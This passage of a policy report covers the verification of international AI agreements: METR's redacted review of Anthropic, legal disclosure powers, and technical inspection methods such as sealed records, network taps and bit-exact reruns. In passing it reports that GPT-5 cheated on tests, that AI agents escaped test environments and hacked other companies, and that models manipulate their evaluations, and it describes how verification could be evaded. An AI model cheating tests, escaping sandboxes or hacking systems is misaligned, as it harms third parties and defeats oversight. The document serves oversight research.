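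Some host countries are instead giving up authority over data centers on their territory. Since 2017 Estonia has kept copies of government records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centers there under foreign law. Such an arrangement would at least make clear whose consent an inspector needed. It would also let a government keep chips abroad without the host being able to inspect them, so an AI treaty would have to cover what its members operate abroad as well as at home.

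### Would Washington and Beijing refuse?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to limit military AI will fail because inspection would expose too much. Statements from 2026 partly support this prediction. Bessent described the American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way would see an inspector who helped China catch up as a military threat, and would be slow to accept a treaty that required inspections.

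China has a different reason to be wary of even a simple count of its chips. Some of its data centers probably contain smuggled American chips. An inspector checking a limit on computing power would find them, and the United States could use the serial numbers to trace and punish the suppliers. If China refused inspections to protect its chip supply, it might seem to be hiding banned training, much as Iraq seemed to be hiding weapons when it was trying to protect Saddam Hussein. An agreement could reduce this problem by forbidding the use of inspection records to enforce export controls, but Congress would probably dislike such an amnesty.

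Shlomit Wagman, a former Israeli official who worked on international rules against money laundering, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries could still cooperate, because neither government gains from losing control of its own systems. She proposes that they agree on warning signs in advance, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appear. She accepts that verification could never be perfect. In her view, it would only have to make cheating likely enough to be caught, and the consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement made more sense.

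Her argument about motive is sound, but the warning signs would be hard to observe from outside. An unusual rise in chip use might show up in power readings or purchase records. To detect other signs, such as AI systems doing a growing share of AI research or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, an inspector would need a company's internal research and test results. An agreement that began at Wagman's early stage could therefore demand more access than one that only limited the number of chips.

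Past inspections give a better reason to think both governments might accept some inspection of AI. China admitted American audit inspectors and export officials once refusing threatened economic harm, and both countries accept international inspectors at their chemical plants. But the United States gained access to the audit files by threatening to bar Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. The equivalent threat in AI is to withhold chips, and it is weaker because Congress is about to block sales of the best chips anyway and China is buying fewer of the rest. American negotiators could offer to restore those sales in return for inspection, if Congress let them and China still wanted the chips.

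The United States would face a harder choice than it did over audits, because China would expect to send its own inspectors. The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, at Magna and at its chemical plants, but under strict limits. It would probably accept a count of chips at commercial data centers most readily, because that would expose the least. Inspection of training runs would require both governments to risk exposing their leading companies' methods to a rival's engineers, and neither has yet suggested it would do so.

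## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies limit what outsiders can see

AI companies let some outsiders examine their models and internal records, but they mostly choose these outsiders themselves and decide how much of the evidence the public can read. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, what METR called "unprecedented access" to its research data. Anthropic then removed from the published findings much of what METR had seen.

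### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, a company could advance faster than governments or its own safety staff can respond. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

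METR saw how much computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training, how unreleased models scored on tests, and what the company forecast for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the full list. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

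On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted information.

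Readers could check the part of the argument that used benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Because the public evidence was ambiguous, METR relied partly on redacted evidence to settle on about two. It admitted that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

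METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the public version to have understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

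METR's review of 20 October covered another section of the same report, on whether models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both reviews, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Anthropic may have made the redactions to protect commercial secrets rather than to look safer, since a rival would want to know how fast its research was going and how it had achieved that speed.

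The access had already proved useful in the spring, when METR reviewed a risk report from February. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but thought the evidence in it was inadequate.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted November report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) recognized the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said it did not prevent the company from showing them to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

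### What other developers show

OpenAI gave METR a different kind of access before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, letting it read the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI-assisted review of that text caught many cases of the model cheating on tests. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to rule out ways the results could mislead. In its published evaluation, METR redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. METR probably needed fewer secrets in 2025 than in 2026 because it was judging what one model could do, not how fast a company's research was moving.

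For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' reasoning. It wrote each company a private report, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish.

In 2025, however, Google DeepMind gave the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, but the company said it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the American government's institute test their models before release. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

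The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so outsiders can test its models without asking. In September 2025 the American institute tested them on its own computers, where DeepSeek could not watch or interfere. In that respect DeepSeek is more open than the leading American companies. But the weights do not show what data DeepSeek used, what unreleased models it has or how its staff use them.

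DeepSeek has also refused to answer a foreign regulator. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data the company collected and whether it used them to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Chinese officials have firmer authority to demand such information under rules from 2023, which require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. The officials must keep commercial secrets confidential.

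### What the law can compel

In Europe and the United States, several laws let officials or opponents in court demand information that a company would rather keep:

| Legal power | What it can obtain | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, and access to a model, including its source code | Officials can ask only for what they need and must protect trade secrets |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, and confidential summaries of risks from models used internally | Companies can redact what they publish but must say why and keep the original for five years |
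| California's AB 2013 | A published summary of training data | No exemption for trade secrets |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Documents and testimony | The FTC cannot publish trade secrets |
| Copyright lawsuit | Data, code and records relevant to the case | A judge limits who can see them |

The EU's powers come closest to an inspection. The European Commission first asks a developer for documents about a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. If the documents are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

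The Commission has held these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and there is little public record of how it uses them. Most of the Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. Officials might therefore struggle to examine a model that a developer uses only for its own research, the kind METR most wanted to know about.

California's SB 53 fills some of this gap by requiring the largest developers to regularly send state officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. But the developers make the assessments and write the summaries themselves. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

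Elon Musk's xAI sued California over its training data law, AB 2013, at the end of 2025. The company argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak by making it reveal its datasets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had described its supposed secrets only in general terms. Companies can usually avoid this problem by describing a secret to the judge in a sealed filing.

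The FTC can question companies without proving that their models are dangerous, because it investigates whether they have treated customers unfairly or deceived them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A company can ask a court to narrow such a demand, but it usually cannot refuse just because the answer is a trade secret. The FTC could probably obtain METR's unredacted report, which Anthropic refused to give the British committee, if the report were relevant to the investigation. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic as well.

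Some trade agreements limit governments' access to source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 forbids each government to demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software, so Canada could not require every American developer selling there to give the Canadian government its training code. But a regulator or court can demand code for a specific investigation if it guards against leaks. Model weights are probably not source code, so the clause may not cover them. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress free to regulate technology companies. The existing clauses would hinder routine inspection, but governments that agreed on an AI treaty could write an exception.

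Copyright cases have produced the most detailed inspections so far. Authors suing OpenAI agreed in 2024 to examine its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. Their representatives had to sign secrecy agreements and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the data. Chemical companies had used much the same methods to protect their plant drawings.

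The New York Times' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines that the company supplied. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased some of the search results. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested. But the lawyers had to repeat a week's work, which shows the risk of relying on equipment that the inspected party controls. A judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, over its objection that this would invade users' privacy.

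In a separate case, authors learned from Anthropic's internal records that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, a fact no voluntary reviewer had made public. The company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle. However, courts can compel such disclosure only when someone with a legal claim sues, and the process can take years.

### The companies' arguments

Companies have good reason to fear the theft of model weights, because a thief could run a dangerous model with its safeguards removed. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers also target evaluators such as METR. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May others probed its systems for internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near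 misses. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face is now in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming one of Anthropic's outside evaluators.

But the danger of theft is a reason not to give outsiders copies of the weights, and METR's study of Anthropic did not require copies. Hundreds or thousands of employees also see things that a handful of evaluators would see. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets. Chemical companies faced the same risk from their own employees. Adding a few evaluators raises the risk only slightly if they work on the company's own computers. Storing several companies' secrets on one evaluator's systems would raise it more.

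Evidence also supports the argument that disclosure helps rivals. When DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, other researchers reproduced parts of it on small models within weeks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report, arguing that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Leading AI companies may already know some of what their rivals withhold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in 2020, and that Google published figures in 2022 showing how a model's abilities depend on its size, data and computing power. They want companies to publish this kind of information again, voluntarily and with exceptions for new breakthroughs. They argue that most or all leading companies in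 the United States and China probably know the general figures already, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead.

The history of GPT-4 partly supports Fist and colleagues. OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method in March 2023, citing both competition and safety. Google and Anthropic still had models of roughly the same quality within about a year, though they might have caught up sooner with those details. Fist and colleagues offer no direct evidence of what rivals know now, and outsiders cannot check their claim because companies have redacted the relevant figures. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it may be able to tell which of one company's secrets the others already know, but it could hardly say so in public without revealing something about each of them.

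Ajeya Cotra of METR would count some help to rivals as a benefit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies need to know how their competitors train and monitor models safely so that they can copy what works, and that they learn this mainly from public documents. Publishing the evidence also lets scientists judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Her argument is strong for safety methods but weaker for figures on research speed, because the facts that would warn the public might also help a competitor catch up. Delaying publication would reduce the harm to the company, but it would also delay the warning.

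Companies also say that customers and investors depend on secrecy. Customers have a strong case, because their conversations can contain medical details or business plans. A single court order can affect a large number of these conversations, as it did with the ChatGPT records in the New York Times case. An evaluator can often avoid the problem by studying the company's own tests instead of customers' conversations.

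The argument that secrecy protects investors is weaker. They would lose money if a leak destroyed a company's lead, but they also need to know what they are buying. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was doing its work. An investor who read only the August report would not have known that the company privately thought its acceleration might exceed a factor of two.

### Invited inspectors and the chemical precedent

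In a September 2026 essay calling on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he supported it.

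Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out some of the terms in October. Evaluators should have the expertise to test advanced models and own no shares in the company. The company would show them information it could not publish, such as details of computing power and training, and the evaluators would publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic also said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

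*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Its findings on the February and August reports suggest that these ties do not stop it from criticizing Anthropic. But the comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor or redact the supervisor's findings.

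Chemical makers came to support inspection when scandals had damaged the whole industry's reputation, the same rules would bind their competitors, and they could help write those rules. AI companies now face some of the same reputational harm. In August 2026, 51 Democrats in the House of Representatives signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. But AI companies would be opening their main product to inspection, whereas chemical companies were giving up weapons they no longer sold.

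The EU and California have rules that bind any large developer doing enough business there, but neither requires the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Until such a law binds every developer, a company that opens its records takes a risk its competitors can avoid. No American law could impose the same duty on Chinese developers in China.

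AI companies helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Amodei's proposal for evaluators at every leading company resembles the chemical associations' 1991 offer to accept random inspections at every capable plant in the world. But the associations represented most of their industry, and AI companies have not agreed on a comparable offer.

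AI companies also have more to protect from inspectors than chemical companies did. Chemical inspectors can usually do their job without a plant's recipe, but METR could not judge how fast Anthropic was advancing without the company's figures on training and computing power. Those were the figures Anthropic least wanted its rivals to see. Companies are therefore likely to resist limits on the speed of research more strongly than a count of their chips or a test of a finished model.

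## 2025 to 2026: methods for checking AI without exposing secrets

Engineers are trying to build systems in which computers compare a company's secret records, such as the figures METR saw at Anthropic, with what the company declared, and the inspector learns only whether they match. If these systems work, they would remove much of the transparency–security trade-off at declared data centers. Researchers have tested several parts of them, but no complete system is known to be in use.

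### Sealed records and random checks

In most of these designs, the operator of a data center first commits to its records by giving the inspector a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. The inspector learns nothing about the contents, but the operator can no longer alter the records unnoticed.

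Later, the inspector picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching files. One or more computers check these files and report only whether they fit the declaration. The sealing has to come first, because an operator that knew which records the inspector would choose could prepare honest versions of just those.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one is

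1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records are false and the inspector checks 300, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Smaller amounts of cheating take more checks to find:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

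The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A data center that answers billions of questions a day needs no more checks than one that answers a million. Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven because each one meant sending foreigners across the Soviet Union, but a computer could make thousands of checks without anyone traveling.

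Sampling can miss a large number of false records if they make up a small share of the total. Suppose a group of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. If its operator falsified one record in 100,000, it would create 170,000 false records daily, and 300 checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding one that day. If the cheating and the daily checks continued for a year, the chance would rise to about 67 percent. Sampling therefore suits rules about large-scale work better than rules that a single request could break.

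At the speeds assumed earlier, a banned training run of 10²⁴ calculations would take about 0.08 percent of a year's chip time at a data center with 100,000 chips. If the operator disguised the run in its records, and each record covered the same amount of chip time, 3,000 checks over the year would have about a 91 percent chance of finding it. This assumes that all the work appears in the records and that a check always recognizes a false one. Most of the engineering goes into making those two assumptions true.

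### One system, from the cable to the verdict

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published a working draft of a complete system. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, assumes two rival states with the best hackers in the world, each ready to cheat if it expects to get away with it. Guards and sensors first make sure that a group of AI chips can communicate only through known fiber-optic cables. A customer's question then goes through the following steps:

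1. The question arrives by cable. A glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a simple device from the inspecting side, which computes fingerprints of the traffic without interpreting it. The tap treats the answer the same way on its way out.
2. The fingerprints leave the building over a separate cable, which also has a splitter, so the operator sees everything the inspector receives. The operator computes the same fingerprints to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It also resends the signal at its own pace, so that the tap cannot hide a message in the timing.
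3. The operator stores the question and the answer, with a list of which fingerprints belong to which job.
4. At some later date, the inspector names a random selection of fingerprints over a one-way link.
5. The operator moves the matching records and the model into a sealed room in the same data center. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster recomputes the fingerprints, and a missing or altered record fails the check.
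6. Each cluster runs the declared model on the question again and compares the result with the stored answer. Software then checks whether the agreement allows that model and that use.
7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides, normally just the fingerprints they checked. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two governments investigate.

Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope, because it is only glass and contains no electronics.

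An operator might also keep undeclared work on its chips and send nothing out. To counter this, the inspector can wipe the chips by filling all their memory with random numbers, then ask for some of them back within a very short time. A machine that had kept something else would not have room for all the numbers and would need longer to fetch the missing ones from elsewhere. Wiping would also erase a half-finished secret training run. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its disks. He treats it as an optional extra. Nobody is known to have shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

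The system works much like portal monitoring at Votkinsk, except that a tap monitors what passes through and computers inspect the contents, so no human inspector sees them. Unlike under managed access, the operator can let the computers read the whole record, because it controls what information leaves the room. That should allow a more thorough check than a person could make.

But data is much easier to get past a gate than a missile, because it can leave in small pieces among legitimate answers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that removes most of the places in network traffic where an operator could hide a message. The main place left is the wording of the model's answers, and inspectors could rule out hidden messages there only if they could reproduce those answers exactly.

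### Getting the same answer twice

Two runs of the same model can give slightly different results even when nobody cheats, because chips round their numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A model does billions of such additions, so an inspector who finds a small mismatch between runs cannot immediately tell cheating from rounding.

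*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical solution in which the inspector reruns the declared model and tests whether any differences from the operator's output look like ordinary rounding. Larger differences would suggest that the operator used another model, less precise numbers or different settings.

A stricter solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several models repeatedly with ordinary software. The results were identical to the last digit when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same, except with a few programs that let parts of a chip add their results in whatever order they finished.

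Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of Nvidia's AI chips on an ordinary processor. He tested it on parts of a small model with 4 billion weights. In one test it reproduced 71 million intermediate numbers exactly, and in another it matched four types of Nvidia chip. A Chinese inspector could therefore, in principle, check work done on American AI chips without trusting one. For a much larger model, Cankaya roughly estimates that checking 3,200 exchanges a day might take about 30 server processors, which is few for a data center with thousands of AI chips.

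These tests covered inference (answering questions) but not training. Training uses more operations whose order can vary, and each step depends on the one before. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputed training steps as well and found only small errors. For inference, however, it found that the compact number format bfloat16 left enough unexplained difference for an attacker to exploit. A more precise format reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

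A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that repeating every training run exactly would force developers to rebuild much of their software, and that they would move serious work to unmonitored chips instead. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already the norm, at least for inference. The commenter accepted this but still thought training much harder to check. Cankaya told another reader that he suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Checking inference also limits training indirectly, because chips that spend nearly all their time producing confirmed answers have little time for anything else.

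### Sensors, proofs and prototypes

Cheaper sensors could help show whether the records leave anything out. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector only on idle time and permitted inference, with no examples of the work it was meant to catch. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short intervals in which the chip was training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that power readings alone could distinguish training from inference if a determined state tried to hide it, and this result gives some reason for more optimism.

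The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency, a data center with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would have about 270,000 false alarms a day. Even if inspectors ignored isolated alarms, the detector would need to be far more reliable before an alarm could justify an accusation. Such a sensor would work best for choosing which records to check.

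Another method is to time a chip as it solves puzzles, because a chip busy with other work takes longer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) presents its measurements as evidence of whether a chip is doing heavy work, not as proof of what that work is.

Cryptography may eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that modern cryptography can already prove claims about a model without revealing its weights or data. That is correct, but the proofs are slow. According to Cankaya's draft, one chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed about 2,000 tokens, the word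 fragments that models read and write. This may be fast enough, because inspectors need only a sample. Ten chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, enough to rule out cheating in more than about 0.3 percent of requests. Proofs for larger models would take longer, and nobody has yet combined them with an exact reproduction of a chip's rounding.

Several groups are building prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's own pilot, which uses network taps and the *DiFR* method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures, so its results are more useful than a builder's own demonstration. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the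 US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

The gateway that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed exists only as a simulation. It handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Specialized equipment can process traffic at the higher speed, so engineering work could probably close the gap. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

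### Four proposals compared

These projects draw on broader proposals that differ in how much they rely on people rather than machines. Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 proposal relies most on people. It would give inspectors more physical access where technology is missing, so it could start soonest but would expose the most information.

They also suggest reducing the exposure simply by limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast connections inside it and slow ones to the rest of the data center. A thousand-word answer takes about 6 kilobytes, while a full set of updates to a trillion weights takes about 2 terabytes. The slow connections could carry answers but would make training a large model across many groups very inefficient. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but would not need to see any code. The weakness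 is that developers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could provide evidence of compliance on its own, and together they would cover one another's gaps. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and failed for unrelated reasons, together they would catch it seven times out of eight. But some of the layers share weaknesses. The taps and the sensors would probably both need trusted computers to analyze their data, and whistleblowing and interviews both fail if everyone involved is loyal.

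Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem harder by assuming that developers can train across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. They still conclude that states could verify compliance with rules for data centers after a few years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

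Their plan would check the sealed records in a neutral data center that both sides oversee. Cankaya would instead put a sealed room in each facility, so that confidential data never leaves the facility, even encrypted. One shared center would be easier to guard than many rooms, but a government would have to send its secrets there.

The neutral center could protect the inspector's secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Harack reports that Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have shown how parties can all inspect a program and then run it on private data from more than one of them. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden while a program uses it. Harack considers this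 good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

The newest proposal comes from a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) sets out three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first relies on people who examine a developer, the second on cryptographic evidence, and the third on equipment in data centers. The paper also discusses how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. This matters because each government would probably be suspicious of a device that only the other had designed.

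| Proposal | Main assumptions | What it protects | Time needed | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political will, and states that try hard to cheat | Code and weights, except where inspectors need access to make up for missing technology | Site visits at once; under two years to design and test one device that could be added to existing chips; years for most other methods | Data limits need only small changes to existing equipment |
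| Baker and colleagues | The work to be checked uses thousands of chips for months | Models, data and code | Interviews and whistleblower programs soon; no date for the technical layers | Some chips already have security features; many other parts unbuilt in 2025 |
| Harack and colleagues | Small sites matter, algorithms improve fast, and treaties may cover secret state work | State and company secrets, and the inspector's tests | A few years of serious effort | A demonstration with confidential computing, but no neutral data center |
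| Shih and colleagues | China and the United States share some AI risks | Depends on the method | More research and testing first | Methods at different stages |

### What the methods leave unsolved

Neither side would trust the other's chips. Cankaya notes that researchers have altered a chip during manufacture without changing its layout, and that the alteration was almost impossible to detect. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya proposes that each side use its own computers and compare the results. But either side could then block a verdict by making its own computers give a different result. The two governments would have to agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate and what to do if there are more.

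Cankaya's design does not cover undeclared data centers, which would have no taps. He considers this problem more political than technical. To solve it, governments would have to track chips from the factory and look for hidden sites, using the methods that Scher, Thiergart and others have proposed. Better monitoring at declared sites would give a cheater more reason to build elsewhere, so a perfect record at every declared site would not show that a country was complying.

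Rules that need judgment are harder to check than rules about quantities. A computer can confirm that a model is on an approved list, but people have to decide which models belong there. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could read the sampled records and look for forbidden uses. If, to use invented numbers, one conversation in 100,000 breaks a rule and the software wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, then in a sample of a million it would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations and at most ten guilty ones. Critics of the draft pointed out that a cheater could hide among these false alarms until the inspectors stopped taking them seriously. Cankaya acknowledges that cheating is hard to tell from error but does not solve the problem.

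All these designs depend on cryptography, some of which now needs replacing. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms without naming the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any verification design is affected. If an operator could make a second file with the same fingerprint as the first, it could later replace a sealed record. Designers can plan for such weaknesses by using the newer standards and making the cryptographic parts replaceable. Some zero-knowledge proofs already resist quantum computers, but they are longer.

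### Secrecy or sovereignty

These methods were designed to answer the objection about secrets, and they only partly answer the one about sovereignty. A government that rejects foreign authority on its territory has little reason to care that a network tap reveals nothing, because it would still have to let a rival install equipment in its data centers and let inspectors visit from time to time to examine the cables and splitters. Cankaya also wants cameras, sensors or even guards to continuously monitor who enters the building and what they touch. In this respect his system is more intrusive than a short inspection and closer to the resident teams at Votkinsk and Magna.

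It does have features that might appeal to a government worried about sovereignty. The sealed room stays in the host country, the host's computers take part in every verdict, and the host sees everything that leaves. The United States and China could inspect each other without an international body in charge, which would avoid the main American objection. China accepted reviews of its emissions once the rules described them as "non-intrusive", and a machine that usually sends out only a list of fingerprints fits that description better than a visiting expert.

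A failed check would reopen the argument over sovereignty. Someone would have to find out whether the cause was cheating or a broken part, which could mean letting foreign engineers see records the system had kept hidden. The host could refuse, just as governments can obstruct an ordinary inspection. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating failures to later versions of his design, partly because it is a political question.

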